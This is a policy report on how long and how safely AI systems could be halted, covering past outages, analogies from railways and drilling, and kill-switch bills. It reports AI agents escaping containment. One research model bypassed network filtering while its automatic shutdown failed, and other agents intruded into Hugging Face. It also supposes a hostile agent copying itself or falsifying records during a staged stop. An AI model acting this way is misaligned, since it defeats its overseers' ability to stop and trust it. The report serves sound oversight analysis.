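If a faulty AI model runs on its provider's servers, the provider can restore the earlier version without anyone visiting the customers. The CrowdStrike outage is a closer comparison for models that hospitals and banks run on their own machines. In both cases, the supplier can quickly stop sending out the faulty version, but copies already installed may need fixing one at a time. Faults could also take longer to detect with AI, since a misplaced decimal point is much less obvious than a crashed computer.

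### From a failed automatic stop to 35 seconds

American companies don't have to keep a way of shutting down their models, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), published by Congressman Ted Lieu's office. Even when a company has built one, the shutdown may fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the company's network filtering and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

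Detection in this case took minutes, so almost all of the delay came after the alert. Once somebody has acknowledged an alert, everyone may wrongly assume that the software has already stopped the system.

OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon reported that the company said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline test environments and an effort to use the company's strongest models to find ways out of them. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Stopping the original run had taken less than three hours, but resuming work took 11 days. OpenAI decided not to continue training the model that had escaped.

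OpenAI has a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers all the company's research inference, including agents run during training and evaluation. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if it goes down itself. The second feature would help with a failure like the one on 20 September, because a breakdown should stop the models rather than leave them running.

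The 35 seconds begin once a person or an automated monitor has decided to stop the job. Under OpenAI's August targets, alerting staff and reviewing the alert could take up to an hour before that. If they took the full hour, the cutoff would be about 1% of the total time. The system covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, where no hospital or bank depends on the output. It is good evidence that one company can make the execution stage very short on machines it controls, but it can't shorten the time needed to find a copy on someone else's machine.

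### Checking that everything has stopped

Verification can be slow even within one company. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every job that used the family of models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Six days later they found another version from the same family still running with little traffic, according to OpenAI. The company owned the infrastructure, had help from outside investigators and knew which models it was looking for.

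Officials checking a halt across several sectors would have none of these advantages. A provider can confirm that it has stopped answering requests, but it can't tell whether a vendor has switched to a copy hosted elsewhere. A hospital can report that it has turned off its dose calculator without realising that its scheduling agent uses the same model. Officials could ask every deployer for written confirmation, as the Pentagon asked its contractors, but that wouldn't catch such mistakes. They would probably have to declare the halt complete without full evidence, or leave it unconfirmed for weeks.

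### Ranges for three kinds of halt

The ranges below are rough judgements based on these cases. They start when someone first notices a problem, because detection can take anywhere from minutes to months. For a subtle fault, it could take longer than all the other stages combined.

| Kind of halt | From first alert to a nearly complete stop | Stage likely to take longest | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
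| One willing provider that runs the model only on its own servers | 1 hour to 1 day | Deciding | Moderate; could be several times longer |
| One sector, under a regulator with the power to order a halt | 2 days to 2 weeks | Tracing | Large; few close precedents |
| Several sectors, with copies outside providers' control | 1 week to many months, and possibly never | Reaching owners | Very large, with no reliable upper limit |

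The time range for a willing provider has the best support. OpenAI's August targets imply a stop within about an hour after monitoring tools detect worrying activity. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users about a day after Amazon's warning. Both companies could disconnect their models quickly once they had decided to. Execution can become the longest stage if the shutdown system fails, as happened on 20 September, and a provider that disputed the danger could take much longer to decide.

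The lower figure for one sector assumes a day for tracing, a few hours for deciding and 15 hours for reaching the last owner. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed about a day to establish the connection after the alert of 19 July. The upper figure adds up the week between the end of that intrusion and its tracing, the three days the FAA took over the 737 MAX, and the four days from the illustration with out-of-date contacts. Tracing takes the longest in both calculations. If the regulator already had a reliable list of which products used which models, tracing might take an hour, and reaching the owners would probably become the longest stage. These precedents come from different industries, though, so a real halt could easily fall outside the range.

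A halt across several sectors is complete only when the slowest owner in the slowest sector has finished. If three sectors each had a 90% chance of finishing within a week, and their delays were independent, the chance of all three finishing by then would be 73%. Providers might stop the copies on their own servers on the first day, which could remove most of the danger if most customers used those servers. Stopping the remaining copies would take much longer.

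Organisations that officials can identify and contact in an emergency would probably take less time to stop using AI than the seven months the Pentagon took to replace Claude. But nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, so officials can't set a deadline for the owners they don't know about.

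## The damage a halt can do

A slow halt leaves a dangerous AI system running longer, but a fast one can also hurt people. Stopping a system too abruptly can cause damage, and so can stopping one that officials should have left alone.

### Escalators, chemical plants and trains

Even an escalator has two ways of stopping. Perez describes a *glide stop*, which slows the steps gradually for ordinary halts, and an emergency stop, which acts at once and can injure riders. The emergency stop is worth the risk to the other riders if someone's clothes have caught in the steps.

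An abrupt stop is much more dangerous in a chemical plant. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power at the wrong moment can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Plants therefore have automatic systems that bring the process to a predetermined safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Under American rules, qualified operators are responsible for emergency shutdown. A court that halts work because of an imminent danger must still let people stay if they are needed for a safe and orderly shutdown.

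On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it. The passenger alarm on current carriages applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely. But passengers who pull an alarm and see nothing happen may try to get out on their own. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. Nobody told them that the crew had received it, and the doors stayed shut. About 13 people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track.

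### The Lac-Mégantic derailment

On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer applied seven hand brakes, but the train needed at least 17 and possibly 26. The air brakes made up the difference, and they were still on when the engineer tested the hand brakes, so the test wrongly suggested that the hand brakes alone could hold the train.

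The air brakes depended on a compressor in the one locomotive still running. That locomotive caught fire after the engineer left. Firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions required, and put out the fire. They discussed the train's condition with a railway controller and a track foreman, who had no background in operating locomotives, and then everyone left.

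With no engine running, air leaked slowly from the brakes. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, about seven miles away. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the town centre at about 1:15 a.m. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada identified 18 causes and contributing factors, including poor training and a badly repaired engine, so the shutdown alone was not to blame. The firefighters had good reason to stop the burning engine, but nobody at the scene realised that it was also helping to hold the train. Canadian and American regulators responded with stricter rules on securing stopped trains.

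Someone who switches off an AI model could disrupt other systems that depend on it. For example, a hospital might turn off its scheduling agent without knowing that another program uses the agent's timetable to order blood for the next day's operations.

### Stopping an AI agent halfway through its work

Suppose the scheduling agent moves an operation by cancelling the old date, booking a new one and then texting the patient. If the hospital revokes the agent's passwords right after the cancellation, the patient has no date and doesn't know it. A staged stop would let the agent finish or reverse the changes it had begun, refuse new work and give staff a list of open cases.

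A staged stop might take only a few minutes, but a hostile agent could use those minutes to copy itself or falsify the list. Staging therefore works much better for a common-mode failure, such as the update that drops decimal points, than for a loss of control.

After a halt, staff have to do the work themselves, and they may be out of practice. A 2025 study looked at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28% of cases before the change and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods and wasn't a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. The result is still worrying because these doctors had started using AI only months earlier and most had many years of experience without it.

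A broad halt could also take tools away from people defending against an attack. Hugging Face used an AI model to help investigate the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and an order to stop all AI models would have deprived it of that help. The Commerce Department's June order had a similar effect on a smaller scale, since the network defenders who used Mythos lost it for two weeks but could still use Anthropic's other models.

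### Outages in 2025 and 2026

No government has halted AI across several sectors, so accidental outages are the best available evidence of how much people depend on it. The table also includes Anthropic's withdrawal of two models for comparison.

| Date | What stopped | Duration | Some of the services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Some of OpenAI's computing capacity | More than 10 hours, with partial service | ChatGPT, Sora |
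| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud | More than 7 hours in all | Gmail, Spotify, Discord |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia | About 15 hours | Signal, Venmo, Lloyds Bank, Perplexity |
| 29 October 2025 | Part of Microsoft's Azure cloud | More than 8 hours | Microsoft 365, Xbox, Alaska Airlines |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic | Almost 6 hours | ChatGPT, Claude, X |
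| 12 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn by Anthropic | 19 days for Fable | Only those two models |

The November outage cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude because the two services, though run by competing companies, relied on Cloudflare. A bank that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both that morning. Some customers restored their websites by routing traffic around Cloudflare, but this also removed its protection against attacks.

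Restarting caused trouble too. In June 2025, Google's engineers found the faulty code within ten minutes and disabled it everywhere within about 40, using an off switch they had built for it. But in one of the largest regions, so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded a system they shared. The engineers had to slow the restarts down, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Amazon fixed its original fault in under three hours but needed most of the day to clear the problems that the fault had caused.

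These cases are good evidence that many services share a few suppliers, but weaker evidence of what an AI halt would do. Most of the 2025 outages took down ordinary websites and payments as well as AI, so they probably exaggerate the immediate effect of losing one model. They also ended within a day, so customers could wait for service to return. The 2026 withdrawal lasted much longer, but Fable had been on sale for only three days, which is hardly enough time for a hospital to come to depend on it.

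### False alarms and seized controls

People who can stop a system will sometimes do so for no good reason. Perez reports that one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

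Honest mistakes are harder to prevent. When Cloudflare's network failed in November 2025, its engineers at first suspected a huge cyberattack, but the cause was an oversized file that the company's own software had produced. An official with the power to halt AI might have ordered a halt based on that suspicion.

Attackers might also take over the shutdown system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had shut the plant down by accident. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers broke into the management network of Viasat's satellite internet service and used legitimate commands to knock tens of thousands of modems across Europe offline. The operators of 5,800 German wind turbines could no longer monitor them remotely.

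Governments have misused shutdown powers as well. Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access for about five days in 2011, during protests against President Mubarak. In the United States, Judge Lin's finding of unlawful retaliation against Anthropic is a reason to worry about how officials might use a general power to halt AI.

### Whether a kill switch would cause the disaster

The Washington Examiner's opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) states the boldest version of the objection in its title, and compares the fears behind one such bill to science fiction. Perez, who supports stopping powers, describes the danger more precisely. Each additional party that can order a halt gives attackers another party to impersonate, and a system that obeys any plausible order "can be commandeered as easily as halted".

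A required off switch could make cyberattacks more damaging by connecting organisations that attackers would otherwise have to break into separately. Anyone who seized the switch could shut down hospitals, banks and utilities together, perhaps on the day of a military attack. This is a realistic fear because the 2022 hack of Viasat's satellite network disabled modems across Europe on the day Russia invaded Ukraine.

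Perez proposes safeguards for halt orders. A mechanism that the AI agent can't influence would have to authenticate each order. The order would identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, give reasons and set conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could get a prompt review. Some bills in Congress and state legislatures include such safeguards.

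Authentication would stop a stranger who had only changed a display name, but it might not have stopped the Viasat hackers, who were already inside the management network. Limiting the scope of each order is better protection, because a channel that can stop only one version of one model is less useful to an attacker. Expiry dates and review restrain officials who misuse the power, but they do little for a patient harmed in the first few hours. Requiring two people to approve each order would help in those hours, though it would cause some delay.

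Companies also need to know whose orders to obey. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. A cloud company that doesn't know which official can order a halt will have trouble recognising a forged order and may waste time checking a real one.

### The 2010 drilling moratorium

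On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous spill. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) says the pause gave officials time to determine whether and how drilling could continue safely.

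Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued on 7 June with other companies. Fifteen days later a federal judge blocked the moratorium. In the ruling, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (Feldman, 2010), the judge found no connection between the government's evidence and "the immense scope of the moratorium". The government's safety report discussed the dangers of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the moratorium covered depths from 500 feet. Most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. Nothing indicated that Salazar had considered a narrower measure, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules. The report also implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, but five of them said they hadn't.

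Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" The FAA grounded every 737 MAX nine years later, but those aircraft shared a design and the suspect software, whereas the rigs belonged to different companies and had different equipment. Halting one version of an AI model after it caused harm would resemble the FAA's order. Halting every company's AI agents because one company's had escaped would be closer to the moratorium, and a court might well treat it the same way.

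The companies gained little from winning. *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013) recounts that Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new order. Six days later, one of his officials confirmed the plan to industry representatives, one of whom took this as a signal not to spend money on resuming work. Salazar issued the new order on 12 July, with the same scope but fuller reasons and more evidence, and lifted it on 12 October, a few weeks early. The trial court held the government in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs, but the appeals court reversed the decision because the injunction had covered only the first order.

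A broad halt can therefore survive a defeat in court if officials quickly replace it with a better-reasoned one. Even a quick ruling may come too late to matter. The court took 25 days to block the moratorium, and Commerce withdrew its June 2026 controls on Anthropic in less time than that.

Estimates of the moratorium's economic damage vary widely. A federal report in September 2010 estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs but no net loss in the region, partly because BP was spending heavily on the clean-up, according to WBUR's *Feds* (2010). The Interior Department had earlier estimated as many as 23,000. The American Petroleum Institute's *New Study* (2010) publicised an economist's forecast of more than 19,500 lost jobs and $5 billion in lost economic activity. Both the administration and the oil industry had an interest in their figures. Perez cites a 2018 law journal article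 by Amanda Hale that puts the loss at roughly 60,000 jobs and notes that rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The moratorium's effects are hard to separate from those of the spill. But ending it would not by itself have brought back all the rigs that left, and an AI company's customers might not return after a long halt either.

### Why reliance on AI can delay a halt

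An official who suspects that a model is dangerous has to weigh the harm a halt would cause, *H*, against the harm it would prevent if the suspicion is correct, *D*. If *p* is the probability that the model really is dangerous, halting does less harm on average than leaving it running when

*p* × *D* > *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H*/*D*

Suppose *D* is 100 on some scale of harm. If hospitals can easily do without the model, *H* might be 5, and the official should act once the probability that the model is dangerous passes 5%. If staff can no longer do the work by hand, *H* might be 40, and the official should wait until it passes 40%. Now suppose the probability starts at just over 5%, and each hour of investigation doubles the odds. In the first case the official acts immediately. In the second, the probability is about 30% after three hours and 46% after four, so the model runs for about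 four more hours.

Greater reliance raises the threshold only when *H* grows faster than *D*. A faulty model used in twice as many hospitals also does twice as much damage, and if *H* and *D* both double, the official needs the same evidence as before. *H* is likely to grow faster once hospitals have got rid of the staff or software that could replace the model. Officials may also demand more evidence than the formula requires, because the public will see the damage a halt does but may never learn what it prevented.

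The few real decisions fit this pattern but don't prove it. OpenAI now pauses research runs after an unexplained alert, while the Pentagon kept using Claude for months after warning of its dangers.

Reducing *H* in advance would let officials act sooner. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to maintain a minimum service when AI stops, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Some actions could also have a built-in delay, so that staff could cancel a bank transfer or recover a deleted file after halting the agent responsible. Such delays would slow work every day, and in an emergency room they could be dangerous. But if a bank could still authorise payments without its AI model, its supervisor could order a halt on much weaker evidence.

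## Proposals for a halting authority

Backup procedures make a halt less harmful, but someone still needs the power to order one. In 2026 lawmakers in Washington, California and Britain proposed either new halting powers or rules requiring companies to build ways to stop their own systems.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office published its terms in a draft dated 13 July. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would give the orders after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

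An order could bind only a company that runs an AI system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others as a hosted service or in a similar way. The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million. The Secretary would update these definitions every year, so the thresholds could change without a new law. Monique Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies would reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure ordinary deployers.

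Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account and shut the system down. When writing these rules, the Secretary would have to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing the model or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred. An incident qualifies if a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It also qualifies, even when no one is hurt, if a system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitoring mechanism or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

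The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check, by inspection or other means, that the system had stopped.

A company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit within 60 days to review the order. The bill gives no such right to a hospital that loses its model. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

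A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model takes in about $1.4 million a day and could hardly afford the fine, but one that earns $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day and could pay it out of revenue. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court order would be harder to ignore.

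### What would count as an incident

If the update that drops decimal points came from a company covered by the bill, a single order could stop the faulty version in the hospital, the bank and the utility. No sector regulator can stop it in all three. But officials might have to wait until the update had caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

They could try to avoid the wait by calling the fault a loss of control. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system acting against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which arguably covers a dose calculator that gives ten times the right dose. However, the definition also requires the system to be pursuing an unintended goal, and a model that misreads a number isn't obviously pursuing anything. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026),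 describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower because it requires an incident to have already happened.

The bill wouldn't have helped the Commerce Department in June either. Officials feared that someone would use a jailbreak to misuse Fable, but a fear of future misuse isn't a covered incident, so they would still have needed export controls.

The draft bill doesn't count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed eight days after the date on the draft. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu cites hacks by rogue agents as a reason to pass the bill. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so that exclusion arguably stopped applying when the agents reached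 the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that its test was still under way.

The revenue threshold is also ambiguous. If it applies to each system separately, a new model would be exempt until at least the following January because it earned nothing the year before. Fable would therefore have been exempt in June, and a model that a company kept for its own research would never be covered. If the threshold applies to all of a company's AI together, a new model from a large provider would be covered immediately.

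Companies would also have 30 days to correct a technical defect that put them in breach. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on 20 September, and the run continued for two and a half hours. A company whose automatic shutdown failed like that in a real emergency might owe no penalty if it fixed the defect within 30 days.

It is unclear whether the bill would require a provider to be able to stop copies on customers' own machines. If so, Anthropic would have to give itself the kind of remote access to military copies of Claude that the government once accused it of keeping. Banks might object as strongly as the Pentagon did. The bill would not cover a developer that published an open-weight model without hosting it, but it could cover a cloud company that earned enough from serving that model.

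### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule in September. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), his AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but the company would decide when to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the request but didn't defeat the bill.

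Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay. Paul had reason to worry about a broad mandate, though a prescription tool is usually simple to turn off. Making a company use its switch is harder, as many of the incidents Perez studied show.

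Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, among recent proposals to require AI kill switches. Some of these proposals would let officials order a shutdown. A bill that only required a switch would, like Kennedy's bill, leave hospitals, banks and utilities waiting for the provider to use it.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the largest new institution. His bill of 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban wouldn't stop an ordinary model that dropped decimal points, and the department could stop one only if Congress also gave it emergency powers over systems already in use.

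None of these bills had good prospects before the November elections. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for action "essentially shut". Senators in both parties expected no legislation to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), even though the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

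### California's veto and its later order

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model and of any copies it controlled. Cloud companies would have needed to be able to shut down the machines of customers who rented enough computing power to train one. The state attorney general could have sued a company that broke the law, but no official could simply have ordered a shutdown.

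Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The decimal-point example supports part of his criticism, since the bill would not have covered a small model that calculates doses, even though such a model could kill patients. SB 1047 would still have put a duty on cloud companies, whereas H.R. 9917 does so only for those that meet its revenue and other conditions.

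On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Recommendations followed on 18 November. A governor can direct state agencies, but requiring every private hospital or bank to obey a halt would normally take a statute. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor could revoke the order. A state law could have effects well beyond California, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco.

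### The British amendment

The British government rejected an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have added a power to halt AI. The bill that ministers introduced in November 2025 already gave the technology secretary a narrower power to direct regulated organisations to act against a cyber threat to national security. It also extended regulation to large data centres.

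That power might reach an AI agent that was attacking computers from a British data centre. It probably wouldn't cover the faulty update, since a misplaced decimal point isn't a cyberattack. The bill's rules also cover large health and electricity organisations but generally leave banks to the financial regulators, so ministers would need another power to intervene at the bank, even in a cyber emergency. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

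### The same fault under each proposal

The table applies the proposals with known terms to the faulty update in a hospital, a bank and a utility.

| Proposal | Who decides on a halt | Model on the provider's servers | Private copy of a closed model | Open-weight copy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Yes, in all three, but perhaps only after 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | Unclear | No, unless a covered company hosts it | Introduced in July 2026 |
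| AI Emergency Button Act | The company selling the model | Only if the company chooses | Only if the switch works remotely | Probably not | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 |
| SB 1047 | The developer | Only if the developer chooses | No, if the developer has no control over it | Only if a cloud company hosts it for a very large customer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Direction under the British bill as introduced | Technology secretary | Probably not, without a cyber threat | Probably not | Probably not | Government rejected the wider amendment |

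Of these proposals, the AI Kill Switch Act would do the most, but its weakest point is its trigger, which is designed for catastrophes. Congress could let the Secretary order a short suspension on good evidence that serious harm is likely, and require stronger evidence to extend it.

### One authority for the whole country

Supporters of a single national authority can argue that it would speed up both tracing a fault and deciding what to do. If hospitals, banks and utilities all had to report AI faults to one office, its staff could notice that three unrelated products were dropping decimal points. They could then write once to the products' shared AI provider, without waiting for the FDA, the SEC and a bank supervisor to compare their cases. A cloud company would also know in advance whose orders to obey.

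The main objection to a single authority is that its mistakes could affect everyone. It might halt a model that hospitals could not safely do without, or wait too long because its director was unconvinced. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic also gives companies reason to fear political misuse. Congress could reduce the danger of delay by leaving other regulators' powers in place, so that the FDA could still act on a dose calculator while the national authority investigated. This wouldn't prevent misuse, so Congress would also need to limit how long orders last and provide quick access to a court.

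Lisa Klaassen and Frazier complain that kill-switch proposals do not make clear who decides, what must be shut down and what would justify it. H.R. 9917 partly answers this complaint. It names a decision-maker, but it is less clear about what must be shut down, because an order might or might not cover private copies. Its justification is precise for deaths and damage but open to argument for unintended goals. Under Kennedy's bill the company decides, so the public must trust its judgement.

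A national authority would also need people who understand the systems it could halt. H.R. 9917 gives the work to CISA, which is already short of staff. The Secretary would have only 90 days after the bill became law to write the first rules.

### Perez's plural scheme

Perez would spread the duty to stop an AI system across everyone who controls part of it. Each developer, deployer and infrastructure operator would have to maintain the capacity to stop an AI agent through the part it controls. An emergency authority could order interruptions to infrastructure such as servers. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence needed to decide whether to stop an agent.

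American law has long required owners of dangerous machinery to install a means of stopping it. Perez notes that in 1893 Congress made interstate railways fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. Under Perez's scheme, the hospital with the faulty scheduling agent would have to keep a list of the agent's passwords and be able to cancel them. The vendor would have to be able to stop the program, and the cloud company would have to be able to suspend the server. If they all refused, the agency could order the cloud company to act.

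The scheme's biggest advantage is that it doesn't depend on who trained the model. A bank that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would have to be able to stop it, even if the developer was abroad or no longer existed. But the agency would still have to find any bank that didn't report its copy.

However, people may fail to act when many of them can. Perez gives the example of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, on 27 February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m., and McCluskey died ten days later.

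A hospital, a vendor and a cloud company might likewise each assume that another was dealing with a faulty agent. Perez's emergency authority partly answers this objection, because it could give a direct order. The law could also name one of the three as the first to act. For the scheduling agent, that should probably be the hospital, since it can cut off access to its own records without affecting the other 39 hospitals.

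The duties would also be expensive for small organisations. A large bank can rehearse a shutdown every month, but a rural hospital may have nobody who understands its vendor's software. The hospital could pay the vendor to maintain the switch, but would then depend on the vendor in an emergency. According to TechTarget, some companies already put terms resembling a kill switch in their contracts with AI vendors. Such contracts could give smaller customers some of the same protection without a new law, if vendors agreed to them.

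### Processors that run on a licence

Licensed processors would let officials halt an AI system without ordering anyone to stop. A chip maker would build a lock into each AI processor, and a licensing office would issue digital permits that expired after a set time. The processor could check that a permit was genuine without connecting to the internet. Once the permit ran out, the processor would stop or slow down until its owner installed a new one. The office would halt a system by refusing to renew the permits of the processors running it.

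This design has the best chance of stopping an open-weight copy whose owner is unknown or uncooperative, as long as the copy runs on licensed processors. The processors stop by default, so nobody has to find the building or persuade the owner.

A permit's length determines how fast a halt works and how much damage a failure at the licensing office could do. The figures below assume that renewal dates are spread evenly and that owners can't renew early. The last column shows what would happen if the office failed for 15 hours, about as long as Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025.

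| Length of permit | Average time to halt a processor | Longest time | Processors stopped by a 15-hour failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | All |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 63% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 9% |

Weekly permits would be far too slow to stop an AI agent that was breaking into hospitals. Hourly permits would be fast enough for some emergencies, but hackers who disabled the office issuing them for an hour could stop every licensed processor in the country. Letting owners renew early would protect them from an outage but would also slow a deliberate halt.

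The more basic problem is that a processor doesn't identify which model it is running. To stop the update that drops decimal points, the office would have to stop the provider's processors and everything else running on them. Licences are therefore a poor tool for a faulty product and might make sense only as a last resort against a loss of control. They also couldn't be used soon, because the technology is undeveloped and the processors already in data centres would take years to replace.

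### Dispersed control as a protection

It may be safer that nobody can stop all civilian AI. Officials can't misuse a power they don't have, and hackers can't steal it. An error by a bank supervisor might disrupt banking without affecting hospitals.

Having several authorities also makes it less likely that all of them will miss a danger, but it increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a regulator has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model in time and a 5% chance of wrongly halting a safe one. If five such regulators judge independently and any of them can halt the model everywhere, the chance of stopping a dangerous model rises to 99.8%, and the chance of wrongly halting a safe one rises to about 23%. If each could give orders only in its own sector, a wrongful halt would do much less damage, but a justified one would leave the model running elsewhere.

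Real regulators would often rely on the same report from the same company, so they would tend to be right or wrong together. Five regulators might then be little better than one at noticing a fault that the company had missed or hidden.

The case for dispersal also leaves out how much control a few companies already have. Anthropic can withdraw a model from every customer on its servers the same day it decides to, and a bank that loses the model has no regulator to appeal to. Giving an official power over the same model, subject to review, would add a risk of political misuse, but the official could also act when the company wouldn't. Dispersal is therefore a strong argument against letting one person stop all AI, but a much weaker one against letting an official suspend one version of one model.

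### Models served from abroad

A halting authority's orders would be harder to enforce abroad. H.R. 9917 doesn't limit its definition of a covered company to American firms, and it would let officials investigate abroad where other laws allow. A foreign provider with offices and customers in the United States would have good reason to obey, but one with neither could ignore the fines. American officials could try to block its service, though users might still reach it through another country.

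For many other governments, the more immediate problem is an American order they had no part in. When Anthropic withdrew Fable in June, customers in Britain and Canada lost access because of a decision in Washington. Under H.R. 9917, a company would have to notify its users where practicable, and those users could include a hospital in London. But the Secretary would have no duty to warn the British government, even though its health officials might need to find another tool for dozens of hospitals that night.

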